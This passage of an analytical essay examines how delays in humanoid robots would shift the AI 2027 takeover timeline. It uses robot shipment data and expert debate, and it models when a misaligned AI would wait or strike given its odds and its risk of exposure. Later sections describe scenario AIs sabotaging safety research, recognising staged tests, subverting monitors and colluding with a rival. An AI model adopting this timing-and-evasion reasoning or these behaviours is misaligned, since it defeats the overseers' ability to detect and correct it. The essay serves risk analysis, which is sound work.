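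The total delay depends on how much of the work on software, bodies and scale-up can happen at once. Suppose good software is five years away, good bodies are eight years away, and the scale-up takes twelve years. If companies start building factories now and improve the robots as they go, capable robots could be widespread in about twelve years. If the scale-up has to wait for a good robot, that would take twenty years. Cotra's forecast assumes that companies automate mental and physical work in parallel. Lee expects a working prototype first, followed by ten to twenty years to reach 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

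### Humanoid robots at the end of 2026

The number of humanoid robots is growing very fast from a small base. The market research firm Counterpoint Research counted about 16,000 installed worldwide in 2025, according to Bug's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* (2026). IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that the firm then counted more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone, bringing that year's total above 38,000.

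These numbers are rough. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint counted about 22,000 humanoid robots worldwide, and the research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports that a Chinese industry alliance claimed Chinese companies alone had shipped more than 30,000. The companies also disagree on what to count. Unitree, one of the two largest makers, objects that its rival AgiBot includes robots with wheels.

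Few of these robots do the kind of work an AI would need. El Diario Web published Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026: 34 per cent went to entertainment, 27 per cent to research and data collection, and 19 per cent to guiding visitors around public places. Manufacturing took 13 per cent and logistics 5 per cent, so only about 3,900 robots went to factories and warehouses. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports that Smart Analytics Global put industrial and commercial uses above 70 per cent, but "commercial" could include a robot that greets customers in a shop.

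Service work accounted for most of the growth later in the year. AgiBot expected to have about 1,000 robots in Chimelong's theme parks by the end of December. Its wheeled models also load and unload machines for electronics and car-parts firms. Robots from another Chinese company, Galbot, have moved from trials to daily work in pharmacies. But a Counterpoint director told ITHome that factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage, and he expected clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

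In one of the better-known factory trials, Figure's robots worked at a BMW plant in South Carolina for eleven months. They loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, according to company claims relayed by International Business Times. That is about 72 parts an hour, for roughly the hours a full-time employee works in eight months. The figures don't show whether a person had to help the robots once a week or once every ten minutes. For self-sufficiency, that matters more than speed, because in Cotra's test nobody is left to help.

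Tesla's robots are at an earlier stage. The company told shareholders in October 2026 that it had built its first production-quality robots on its line in Fremont, California, but it gave no output figure or price. The first units will collect training data before doing productive work in Tesla's factories, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026).

If robot numbers keep growing, however, they could become large within a decade or so. The table adds up all the robots built from 2026 on, starting with 50,000 that year. Counterpoint expected the industry to pass that total, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). The slowest growth rate in the table is roughly what Smart Analytics Global expects up to 2030, and the fastest is roughly the growth from 2025 to 2026.

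| Yearly growth in output | Total passes one million | Total passes 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 2031 | 2039 |
| 2 times | 2030 | 2036 |
| 3 times | 2029 | 2033 |

Doubling every year would take eleven years to reach 100 million robots, which is within the ten to twenty years that Lee allows for a scale-up. He and Cotra therefore roughly agree on how fast a scale-up would go, but disagree about whether it has started. Lee doesn't think current robots are good enough to count, and his median of fifty years leaves thirty or forty to develop a robot worth making in such numbers and overcome the other obstacles.

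In the debate, Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate a steady doubling if everyone agreed that robot bodies were as good as human ones. Lee accepted that production costs fall predictably as output grows, but said that repair was a separate problem. A short calculation supports him. If output doubles every year and robots last three years, seven-eighths of the robots ever built are still working. If they last a month and nobody repairs them, only about 6 per cent are still working.

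### Turning a car factory into a robot factory

Kokotajlo's case for a much faster build-up starts with how badly investors and governments would want it. A company with superintelligence would have repaid its investors many times over, so they would be eager to fund its next projects. Governments would expect to lose wars to any rival with a self-multiplying industrial base. He told 80,000 Hours that the company would buy car factories, or form partnerships with their owners, because robots probably use similar materials and components to cars. The factories would make humanoids, mining robots, construction robots, driverless vehicles and the machine tools for more factories.

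Kokotajlo and his co-authors based their fivefold speed-up over wartime conversions on differences between human managers. The best managers are far faster than average ones, and Kokotajlo supposes that Musk might be twice as fast as other leading industrialists. He argues that people therefore don't seem to have reached a natural limit, and that a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as the best of them.

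The differences between managers suggest room for improvement, but they don't show how much. Some of the time goes on casting metal, moving machines and waiting for test results, and even a perfect manager could save only part of that time.

Tesla has since tried a conversion like the one Kokotajlo describes. Musk announced in January 2026 that the company would stop making two car models in Fremont. Tesla built the last of these cars in early May, cleared the line in 46 days, and had begun making robots by 21 October, so the conversion took about five and a half months. Most of the equipment for making a million robots a year is already there, but Musk expects it to take at least another year to reach the corresponding 20,000 a week.

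At five times that speed, the conversion would take about five weeks and the ramp-up about ten. The million robots a month in AI 2027 would require roughly twelve such lines at full output. Tesla's long-term targets for its California and Texas plants total 11 million robots a year, nearly as many. So a million a month isn't absurd, though Tesla has postponed Optimus several times.

The evidence from Fremont also counts against a quick build-up. Tesla cleared the floor quickly, but it is still changing the robot's design and working on its AI, reliability and service life. According to Infobae, Tesla calls this the hardest production ramp in its history because humanoid robots have no supply chain of their own. Kokotajlo is partly right about the components, since the three suppliers that Tesla approved in September (Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua) also make car parts, but a car-parts maker still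 has to learn to make robot hands.

His historical examples have a similar limitation, because they show how fast people can increase production of a machine that already does its job, which a humanoid robot mostly doesn't yet. When American car plants switched to making bombers in the Second World War, the bombers already flew. Kokotajlo also points out that Ukraine now makes several million drones a year, up from, he guesses, a few hundred when the war began. Many of those drones fly only once, so they don't need joints that last for years.

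Rodriguez raised the slower parts of the process, such as changing the regulations on what a factory may make. Kokotajlo replied that his wartime examples already included such obstacles, and people overcame them. He had also looked into several critics' claims that a mineral such as lithium would run short, and found none that changed the basic story.

Kokotajlo doesn't think the robots have to match people in every respect. Aeroplanes still can't repair themselves as birds do, but they are extremely useful. Lee used the same comparison to argue that some human abilities might need a completely different technology. Kokotajlo's argument is more convincing for most factory work, where engineers can change the job to suit the machine. If the robots have to survive for a long time without people, Lee's is more convincing, because something has to do the repairs that the machines can't do on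 themselves.

### Delivery robots and driverless cars

Lee's forecast relies heavily on what happened to robots that already worked. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University in Virginia to see Starship's delivery robots, which were boxes on wheels that carried lunch at four miles an hour. He wrote at the time that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. Starship is now far bigger, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though Lee doesn't think the hardware needed any major breakthrough. He suspects that the work of making the robots reliable, the cost of the people who maintain them, and low profits slowed their spread.

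Low profits might not hold back the automation of AI's own supply chain. Collier suggested that there was much more money in automating a chip factory than in delivering lunch. Lee wasn't sure, because unless the factory ran much faster without people, the owner would save only a few thousand salaries. Cotra answered that the main gain would come from building more factories, since AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that the obstacle was a shortage of tacit knowledge, which is hard to move out of Taiwan.

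Driverless cars are a better comparison, because Cotra and Lee both find support in them. Cars had the hardware to drive themselves long before they had the software, which fits Cotra's view that software is the main thing holding humanoids back. But Waymo now has software that works, and Lee still expects it to take years before most taxis are driverless, because Waymo has to build vehicles and get permission from regulators in one place after another.

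Tesla's taxi service is still tiny. By October 2026 its cars had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). About 150 ordinary American drivers cover that distance in a year. The company also reported eightfold growth in a single quarter, so the total could be much higher a year later.

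Regulators are strict with driverless cars partly because the cars share roads with people who never agreed to the risk. A robot in a fenced industrial zone could make more mistakes without hurting anyone, and the zones in AI 2027 are exempt from ordinary regulation. Robots might therefore spread faster there than Waymo's cars have in cities. But their motors wouldn't last any longer there, and a robot that often needs rescuing would still depend on people.

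These precedents all involve human engineers. The forecasts differ most over whether minds much better than ours would speed up physical work nearly as much as thinking. Kokotajlo assumes they would, since superintelligence should overcome any obstacle faster than people did. Cotra largely agrees, although she is less sure how hard the physical work will be. Lee accepts that machines might be clever enough fairly soon, but still expects the process to take decades because of capital costs, repairs and the many jobs that a robot can't quite finish.

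Cotra has noticed that each side can explain why the other is wrong. People who expect slow change remember that earlier generations also predicted explosive growth, and that electricity, television and computers never produced it. People who expect fast change look into specific bottlenecks and find that each might slow growth from its most extreme possible rate but wouldn't hold it near today's 2 per cent a year.

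Tesla's experience suggests that a robot build-up lasting several years after superintelligence is more plausible than a one-year build-up. Robot hands need testing for wear, suppliers need new production lines, and chip factories and mines need automating too. A wait of several decades would also be surprising, because Starship and Waymo, Lee's examples of slow progress, didn't have millions of expert AIs helping. Cotra's possible route through tiny, partly biological machines could shorten the build-up, but nobody has a good way to estimate how likely that is.

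### What would change their minds

Collier asked both of them what they would expect to see in the next two or three years if self-sufficiency were about ten years away. Leaving aside the biological route, Cotra would first want to know why robots don't have good hands. Perhaps nobody knows how to make one, or perhaps someone could build an excellent hand for $100 million but has no profitable reason to do it. In the second case, the price might fall with practice. She would like to see graphs of how quickly robot hands are improving and how many humanoid robots companies make.

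She would also watch general-purpose robot control. In 2025, Google DeepMind released videos of robots coping with small unexpected changes around them. She expects this technology to improve meaningfully within a couple of years. If it stagnated completely, she would push back her forecast for the robot route.

Lee would watch how many humanoid robots there are, what they can do, and particularly what they cost and how easily people can repair them. He thinks a large supply of cheap, reliable robots could be very useful even with poor hands, because people could redesign other machines to suit them, for example by fitting bigger knobs. He would therefore take a rapid increase in humanoids as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good.

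The shipments of 2026 look like the beginning of such an increase, but the share of robots going into industrial work, and how long those robots last, would be better evidence. A robot that can dance at a trade fair may be cheap and popular without being able to replace a factory worker. According to Bug, Counterpoint had predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72 per cent of new humanoids in 2027. Manufacturing and logistics took about 18 per cent in the first half of 2026, so whether that prediction comes true will be a fairly clear test for Lee within a year.

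Cotra and Lee disagree about how to interpret the spread of non-humanoid robots. Cotra would count any machine that takes over a human task in making chips or power as progress, whatever its shape. If automation weren't spreading through that work, she would conclude that progress was slower than she expected. Lee thinks specialised robots could spread widely while people keep carrying parts to them and fixing them, so he would take rapid progress in robotics with very few humanoids as a sign that people were still essential. If companies could put humanoids into more and more jobs, he could see the robots replacing the whole workforce after a decade or so.

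American Machinist's *Robot Demand Surges as Manufacturing Expands* (2026) reports that semiconductor, electronics and photonics companies in the United States and Canada ordered 97.6 per cent more robots in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That figure doesn't show which human tasks the robots had taken over, as Cotra would ask, or who repairs them, as Lee would ask.

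## How a delay in robots moves the takeover date

Robots could arrive later than they do in AI 2027 because AI progress as a whole is slower, or because robots lag behind the software. In the race ending, the AI depends on human workers for about two years. If superintelligence and robots both come five years late, the AI still depends on people for about two years, but that period starts five years later. If only the robots come five years late, the AI depends on people for about seven years.

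AI 2027's forecast dates have moved later and then earlier again since the scenario was published. These revisions concern the software, so they illustrate a change that could shift the whole timeline.

### Revised dates for the software

The authors forecast two milestones on the way to superintelligence, and an AI could reach either one without robots. A company has an Automated Coder once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. TED-AI, short for top-expert-dominating AI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. In their recent forecasts, the authors use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean TED-AI.

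In *AI Futures Model*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (December 2025) presented a forecasting model that put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than their earlier models had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before it can do all the coding.

The dates then moved earlier in April, when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo. He had thought an Automated Coder would need to be able to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80 per cent reliability, and he cut the three years to one.

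*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again in August. Its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so any slowdown that governments impose would push the dates later.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
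| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Early 2029 at the latest | About four years after Kokotajlo's |

The first two rows come from AI Futures Project's record of its authors' past forecasts. The April 2026 row subtracts a year and a half, because Kokotajlo and Lifland both said their medians had moved earlier by that much. The last row is less exact because it relies on the Lifland and colleagues discussion thread, where a reader remarked that Kokotajlo's median was less than two and a half years away and Lifland agreed that the gap between his median and Kokotajlo's had stayed about the same. Kokotajlo's median was at one point more than two years later than when AI 2027 came out, and is therefore now less than a year later.

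Small changes in assumptions can move these dates a long way. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing one setting in the December model could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The setting controls whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially.

By August, Lifland and colleagues gave most weight to a method that depends much less on this assumption. It starts from how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that these programmers already work twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to working 20 times as fast. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times the speed without AI, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and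 puts the Automated Coder at around May 2028. Two other methods, which extrapolate company revenue and the length of coding tasks, gave similar dates. Lifland and colleagues found this agreement somewhat encouraging but remained very uncertain.

All three methods measure software or its sales, so none of these dates would change if robot hands kept wearing out after a week. The revisions help date the start of the period of dependence, but they help date its end only if robots follow superintelligence by a fixed interval. One of the authors seemed to assume something like a fixed interval when he answered a reader on the AI Futures Project blog after the December update. He thought AI 2027 still had the sequence of events basically right, but that "it'll take like two years longer or so". If that delay applies to every event, people lose control at the end of 2029, the machines can replace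 them in late 2031, and the killing comes in mid-2032.

### Delays that stretch or shrink the gap

Slower progress might also lengthen the scenario instead of only delaying it. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has advanced at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in AI 2027. The scenario takes 32 months from its publication to superintelligence. At 75 per cent of that speed, it would take about 43 months, until late 2028. If robots also advanced at 75 per cent speed, the two years of dependence would become two years and eight months. However, the estimate covers progress in AI, and robots might be advancing at a quite different pace.

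If superintelligence is delayed and robotics isn't, the gap between them shrinks, because human engineers keep improving robots in the meantime. Lifland told AXRP that his median time from an Automated Coder to superintelligence was two years, but he gave roughly a one in five chance that it would take ten years or more. If it took that long, robots could be common before any AI was able to seize control, and the period in which such an AI would still depend on humans might hardly exist.

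If robots are late, superintelligence might come somewhat later too, though its delay would probably be much shorter. Lifland expects the later stages of AI progress to go faster than his group's model predicts, mainly because AI will help design and produce chips and automate the wider economy. Much of that requires machines that do physical work.

All of this makes the length of the gap hard to forecast, and subtracting one median date from another is unreliable. Lifland gave AXRP medians of 2032 for an Automated Coder and 2035 for AGI, but his median for the time between the two was only about a year and a quarter. Both steps have a small chance of taking very long, which pushes the later median back further than the typical gap would suggest. Similarly, subtracting Kokotajlo's median for AGI from another forecaster's median for self-sufficiency can give a much longer period of dependence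 than either of them would expect.

### When waiting for robots pays

If only the robots are late, a misaligned AI has to choose between waiting longer and acting earlier at greater risk. A simple model, which uses invented numbers and is not from AI 2027, can illustrate how the length of the delay affects this choice.

Suppose the AI makes one open attempt to take lasting control, *t* years after its first real chance. Success means that it wins and keeps running afterwards. The model needs two quantities:

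- *p*(*t*) is its chance of success if it moves after *t* years.
- *h* is the hazard rate, the chance per year that people expose or replace the AI, or that a rival beats it, while it waits.

If *h* stays constant, the chance that the AI is still in position after *t* years is e^(−*ht*). Its overall chance of success is then *p*(*t*) × e^(−*ht*), and it chooses the *t* that makes this as large as possible.

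When *p* rises smoothly, the AI should keep waiting as long as *p*′(*t*)/*p*(*t*) is greater than the hazard rate *h*. This ratio is the yearly growth in the AI's chance of success relative to its current level. If the chance is rising from 50 to 54 per cent this year, it is growing by 8 per cent, so the AI should wait if the hazard rate is 5 per cent but not if it is 10 per cent.

Robots might instead bring most of the gain at once, when the last essential human job disappears. The AI then has to compare moving now with moving after the robots arrive. Say its chance of success is 0.60 without them and 0.99 with them, and they are *R* years away. Waiting gives it an overall chance of 0.99 × e^(−*hR*), which beats 0.60 only if

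*R* < ln(0.99/0.60)/*h*, or about 0.50/*h*.

The table gives the longest wait that is worthwhile, for this AI and for a weaker and a stronger one.

| Chance of success without robots | Hazard rate 1% a year | Hazard rate 5% a year | Hazard rate 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 229 years | 46 years | 11.5 years |
| 0.60 | 50 years | 10 years | 2.5 years |
| 0.90 | 9.5 years | 1.9 years | 6 months |

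The weak AI waits longest because it loses only a one in ten chance of winning if someone exposes it. Suppose robots are ten years away and the hazard rate is 20 per cent a year. The weak AI has only about a 14 per cent chance of going unexposed that long, but if it does, it will almost certainly win. Its overall chance of winning by waiting is therefore about 13 per cent, which is still better than 10 per cent.

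An AI that could probably win today has more to lose by waiting, so it needs a much safer position before it will wait for robots. AI 2027 gives Agent-5 both a plausible chance of winning and a very safe position. On AXRP, Lifland also asked what the AI loses by waiting. He thought the biggest risk was that people would decide to take back control, and said that the AI in the story knows this is extremely unlikely. With the middle row's numbers, waiting two years is better than acting now at any hazard rate below 25 per cent. Agent-5's patience is therefore easy to explain, even if the story overstates how safe it is from discovery.

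Lifland also mentioned freak natural events, such as a solar flare or an asteroid, as a possible risk of waiting. These belong in *h* only to the extent that taking over would protect the AI from them. A solar flare that wrecked the power grid would also be a serious problem for an AI that had just taken over and had no repair robots.

### How the strike date responds

At a hazard rate of 1 per cent, the AI in the middle row waits for the robots unless they are more than 50 years away. A ten-year delay in robots therefore postpones its open move by about ten years.

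At 20 per cent, by contrast, the same AI would wait two years for robots, because that would raise its overall chance of success from 60 to 66 per cent. It would not wait three years, because its chance would then fall to 54 per cent. If people slowed robot development by a year, the AI's best time to act would move from late 2029 to December 2027, so a longer robot delay can bring an open takeover forward.

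This jump arises partly from assuming that robots arrive all at once. In a more gradual version, the AI starts with a 60 per cent chance of success, and half of the remaining gap to 99 per cent closes every year. At a hazard rate of 5 per cent, it does best to wait about two and a half years and move with a 92 per cent chance. If half the gap takes five years to close, it waits about 2.9 years but moves with only a 73 per cent chance. If half the gap takes 20 years to close, it moves immediately. At a hazard rate of 1 per cent, the waits in these three cases are about 5, 13 and 16 years. The longest wait, about 17 years, comes when half the gap takes roughly 15 years to close, and the AI moves immediately only if that takes about 45 years or more. Modest delays therefore tend to postpone the move, while very long ones bring it forward, and the hazard rate determines how long a delay must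 be to do so.

The hazard rate probably won't stay constant. In AI 2027 it falls steeply once Agent-4 has survived the committee's vote. Suppose the hazard rate is 20 per cent in the first year and 1 per cent a year after that. An AI with a 60 per cent chance of success if it strikes early would wait 12 years for robots, since its overall chance would then be about 73 per cent. It would not wait 42 years, because its chance would fall to 54 per cent. But if it survived the first year anyway, it would wait out the remaining 41, with a chance of about 66 per cent. In this example the AI is most likely to strike early during the first year, while people still have a reasonable chance of catching it. After that, a long robot delay gives it little reason to hurry.

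### What the model leaves out

In the model, the AI can only wait for the robots to arrive, whereas in AI 2027 Agent-5 speeds up their arrival. The formula depends on the hazard rate multiplied by the length of the wait, so the AI should accept up to twice the yearly risk to halve the wait. A delay that would last ten years with human engineers might be much shorter with a superintelligence directing them, though testing and construction would still take some time.

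The AI also wouldn't know exactly when robots would be ready. Suppose they are equally likely to take two years or 42, the hazard rate is 5 per cent, and the early chance is again 0.60. The AI would do better to wait two years than to move immediately, even though the average wait for robots is 22 years and the table allows only ten. If the robots arrived by then, it would move with a 99 per cent chance of success, and if they didn't, it could still move with a 60 per cent chance. Allowing for the risk of exposure during those two years, its overall chance is about 72 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if it moved immediately. An AI that is unsure when robots will be ready can therefore do best by waiting at first, then moving without them if they take too long.

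A rival AI is harder to include in the formula. The risk of it catching up can be added to the hazard rate, but the rival also chooses when to move. If each AI fears that the other will move first, both may act earlier than they would if they faced only people. In AI 2027, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart avoid this by making a deal.

The model also gives an early victory the same value as a late one. An AI that wins before it has robots still has to keep human workers alive and cooperative, and may get much less of what it wants in the meantime. If an early victory were worth only 80 per cent as much, the AI with a 0.60 chance and a 5 per cent hazard rate would wait up to about 14 years for robots instead of ten.

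The most important omission is that an AI may never need to seize power openly. If people already follow its advice and can't effectively switch it off, it has most of what a coup would give it. It might then have no reason to kill anyone, or some slight reason to keep people alive. Robots would end its dependence on people without causing anything they would recognise as an attack.

### The race ending with later robots

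The next table applies robot delays of 3, 10 and 40 years to the three dates of the race ending. These are conditional calculations, not forecasts. They assume that the software in AI 2027 arrives on schedule, that the AI waits for robots, and that it then kills people after the same interval as in the published story. For comparison, the final row shifts the whole timeline by two years.

| Case | People lose effective control | Machines can replace people | Extinction | Period of dependence | Hazard rate above which the AI would not wait |
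|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | About the end of 2027 | Late 2029 | Mid-2030 | 2 years | 25% |
| Robots 3 years later | About the end of 2027 | Late 2032 | Mid-2033 | 5 years | 10% |
| Robots 10 years later | About the end of 2027 | Late 2039 | Mid-2040 | 12 years | 4% |
| Robots 40 years later | About the end of 2027 | Late 2069 | Mid-2070 | 42 years | 1.2% |
| Everything 2 years later | About the end of 2029 | Late 2031 | Mid-2032 | 2 years | 25% |

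The last column again assumes that an early takeover attempt has a 0.60 chance of success. A weaker AI, with a 0.10 chance, would wait out even the 40-year delay at any hazard rate below about 5.5 per cent.

The loss of control stays at the end of 2027 in every row where only the robots are late, because Agent-5 doesn't need robots to take control. But the loss would be less final if robots were late. In AI 2027, December 2027 is probably people's last real chance, and the robot economy follows soon after. If the hazard rate for the AI being dislodged were 5 per cent a year, it would have a 90 per cent chance of keeping its position through the two years in the published story. That chance would fall to 78 per cent with robots 3 years late, 55 per cent with a 10-year delay, and 12 per cent with a 40-year delay. In most versions of the 40-year case, people or a rival would have dislodged the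 AI long before 2069, and historians would not describe 2027 as the point of no return.

If the hazard rate is above the figure in the last column, the AI takes over openly at about the end of 2027 instead of waiting. An AI that wants to survive would still need human workers then, so this does not bring extinction forward to 2027. With robots ten years late and a hazard rate of 5 per cent, people would know they had lost control and might then live under the AI for 12 years before it could do without them. An AI might gamble on killing them somewhat sooner if it thought its machines could take over the remaining work in time.

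The extinction dates are the least certain in the table, even if the AI is willing to kill everyone. In AI 2027, it kills everyone roughly half a year after it stops needing people, when its fast-growing industry has run out of other land. That interval would probably stay short if robots were delayed by a single missing invention, such as a durable hand, and industry grew rapidly afterwards. If robots were late because factories were slow to multiply, the industry would also take longer to fill the available land. With growth at a fifth of the speed, half a year would become two and a half years, and the extinction date in the ten-year row would move from 2040 to about 2042.

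## What the extra years change for people, states and rival AIs

If robots arrived ten years late in the race ending and the AI waited for them, humanity would survive until about 2040 instead of 2030. On a hopeful view, people might use those years to learn to recognise a misaligned AI, build a safer one, prepare defences, agree on international limits, or bargain while the AI still needed their labour.

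In AI 2027, however, people have lost effective control by the end of 2027, before the extra years begin. Scientists, generals and diplomats keep working, but they rely on advice from the AI they would have to oppose. A year of delay is therefore much more useful if it comes before institutions depend on a misaligned AI.

### Defences that advance with the attacker

Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *My response to AI 2027* that people could defend themselves much better than the race ending allows. He objected that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing, and technology for uploading minds, by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he reasoned, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings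 with sensors, lamps and air filters.

He roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut the transmission of airborne disease by a factor of four, telling infected people at once so that they can isolate by a factor of three, and a modest boost to immunity by a factor of 1.5. If these effects multiply, transmission falls eighteenfold. That would be just about enough to stop measles from spreading, since one case infects about 12 to 18 people in a population without immunity. The measures might overlap, though, and an engineered disease could be harder to stop.

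Buterin thinks such defences could deter a superintelligence from attacking, though he doesn't expect them to win a war against one. He argues that an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose from an attack that partly fails. This argument applies well to the AIs in AI 2027, because they value reliability far above speed.

The defences work only if some police and armed forces are outside the AI's control, the AI cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and it has not persuaded people that they have nothing to defend against. Buterin is optimistic about defending against hacking in the long run, because developers could use superhuman bug-finders on their own code before releasing it. To counter persuasion, he wants people, or at least the main decision-makers, to have loyal AIs of their own that check what a more powerful AI tells them.

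Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He imagines the leading companies absorbing or crushing their competitors in 2028, although the published story doesn't mention this. OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs would then develop almost all new technology, including the filters and sensors. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, added that if a defence would stop the AIs, they could fail to produce it or supply a poor version.

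Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could transform the economy, thought people might notice. OpenBrain's staff could ask the AI for a list of the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own. If the AI missed an excellent idea, that would be some evidence against it. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could make a show of funding many defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it, and people would never agree that the omissions proved anything. But he accepted that this would be different if everyone at OpenBrain already distrusted the AI.

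Late robots would strengthen Buterin's case. Kokotajlo pointed out that even if France protected its power grid from hacking, it would still have to beat a huge force of robots and drones built in America and China. If robots came ten years late, that force would be far smaller for most of the 2030s. Kokotajlo also feared that an aligned AI six months behind a misaligned one would lose. Davidson thought a six-month lag would be fine if a takeover had to wait years for physical infrastructure. Six months is a quarter of the two years the AI depends on people in the published story, but only a twenty-fourth of the 12 years it would depend on them if robots came ten years late.

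Both points assume that somebody has a trustworthy AI and is free to use it. Buterin's reply gives good reason to doubt that the killing would be as quick and complete as in AI 2027, and Kokotajlo also expects reality to be messier. The reply gives less reason to think people would keep control in 2027, when the officials who could order the defences trust Agent-5.

### Detection, safer models and treaties

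More time could improve the kind of evidence OpenBrain has against Agent-4. In *AI 2027*, adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as if they had been putting effort into sabotaging it. Probes that read the model's internal activity suggest that it is thinking about deception and takeover, but they also give false alarms. Staged tests are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's daily work, so it recognises them and behaves well.

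With a few more years, researchers might build tests that an AI couldn't recognise and probes that rarely raised false alarms. Replying to Kokotajlo, Lifland argued that being able to check an AI's goals in 2028 would matter more than being able to build an aligned human-level AI. Misaligned AIs would need such methods to design their own successors, and would have to keep people from discovering the methods. He thought a superintelligence could probably manage this, but that having to do so might seriously constrain an AI only somewhat above human level.

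OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a safer, more transparent successor, even if it is less capable. Company leaders hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind. They might accept a pause more readily if a rival would need many years to turn a software lead into a robot army, though officials in the scenario also fear cyberattacks, which require no robots. But once Agent-4 has designed Agent-5, a long wait for robots gives the AI more time to design further models that serve its own goals.

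The best chance of a treaty also comes early. In August 2027, China has only 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power and fears losing the race, so it has reason to want arms control. It approaches American diplomats, but they reach no agreement. Two months later, after a whistleblower reveals the evidence against Agent-4, European leaders, India, Israel, Russia and China all call for a pause. By the time America and China make a deal in 2029, both governments are taking advice from misaligned AIs that have already made a deal with each other.

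People's labour gives them bargaining power until machines can do their jobs, and they don't have to invent or negotiate anything to get it. But they won't use that power against an AI they trust.

### What quiet years show

A long wait for robots would also mean years without a disaster, and people might reasonably take comfort from that. How much comfort they should take depends on how likely a misaligned AI would have been to reveal itself in that time.

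Suppose people start with a 30 per cent belief that the AI is misaligned. Let *r* be the chance per year that a misaligned AI would reveal itself, including by failing a test, and assume that an aligned AI never causes a false alarm. After *n* quiet years, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the AI is misaligned as

0.3 × (1 − *r*)^*n* / [0.3 × (1 − *r*)^*n* + 0.7].

All the numbers here are illustrative.

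| Chance per year that a misaligned AI would reveal itself | After 5 quiet years | After 10 quiet years | After 40 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% | 26% | 16% |
| 10% | 20% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 7% | 1% | Almost zero |

Five years without a detection remove most of the suspicion that an AI is misaligned if its monitors catch 30 per cent of misaligned AIs a year, but hardly any if they catch 2 per cent. Someone who assumed the 30 per cent rate when the true rate was 2 per cent would put the chance that the AI is misaligned at 7 per cent instead of 28.

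People wouldn't know the correct row either. Suppose a misaligned AI is equally likely to be clumsy, with a 30 per cent chance of revealing itself each year, or patient, with a 2 per cent chance. If five years pass without the AI revealing itself, the probability that it is misaligned falls from 30 to about 19 per cent. But if it is misaligned, the chance that it is the patient kind rises to 84 per cent. People would be right to become less suspicious, but most of the remaining risk would come from a patient AI, which further quiet years would do little to rule out.

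In AI 2027, weeks without visible trouble reassure people even though Agent-5 has subverted the monitoring. Waiting longer would not fix this. People would learn more from a year without visible trouble if they had first shown that their monitoring could catch AIs deliberately trained to deceive.

### Why everyone would hurry to build robots

During those quiet years, a misaligned AI that depended on people would have a strong reason to promote robots. It wouldn't need to lie about their benefits, because robots would raise output, ease labor shortages and do dangerous jobs.

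Governments already want robots for similar reasons. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, noted that if China's plans for "embodied AI" (AI that acts through robots and other machines) succeed, the technology could help with the country's sluggish economy and ageing population, and could in theory become a key pillar of its economic and military power. According to MERICS, a German institute that studies China, embodied AI is a priority in the country's five-year plan to 2030. In the United States, SCSP, a think tank concerned with technological competition, calls in its *Robotics Memo* (2025) for a robotics industry that doesn't rely unduly on China. A government that held back its robot industry as a precaution against AI would lose ground to a rival state it already feared.

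Fast growth would make this fear worse. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, calculates that if the American and Chinese economies started equal and grew by 150 and 100 per cent a year, America's would be nine times as large as China's after ten years. America could then easily crush its rival. If slow robots kept growth to 15 and 10 per cent, America's economy would be only about 1.6 times as large. A delay in robots could therefore make the contest between the two states less urgent, provided both expected it to last.

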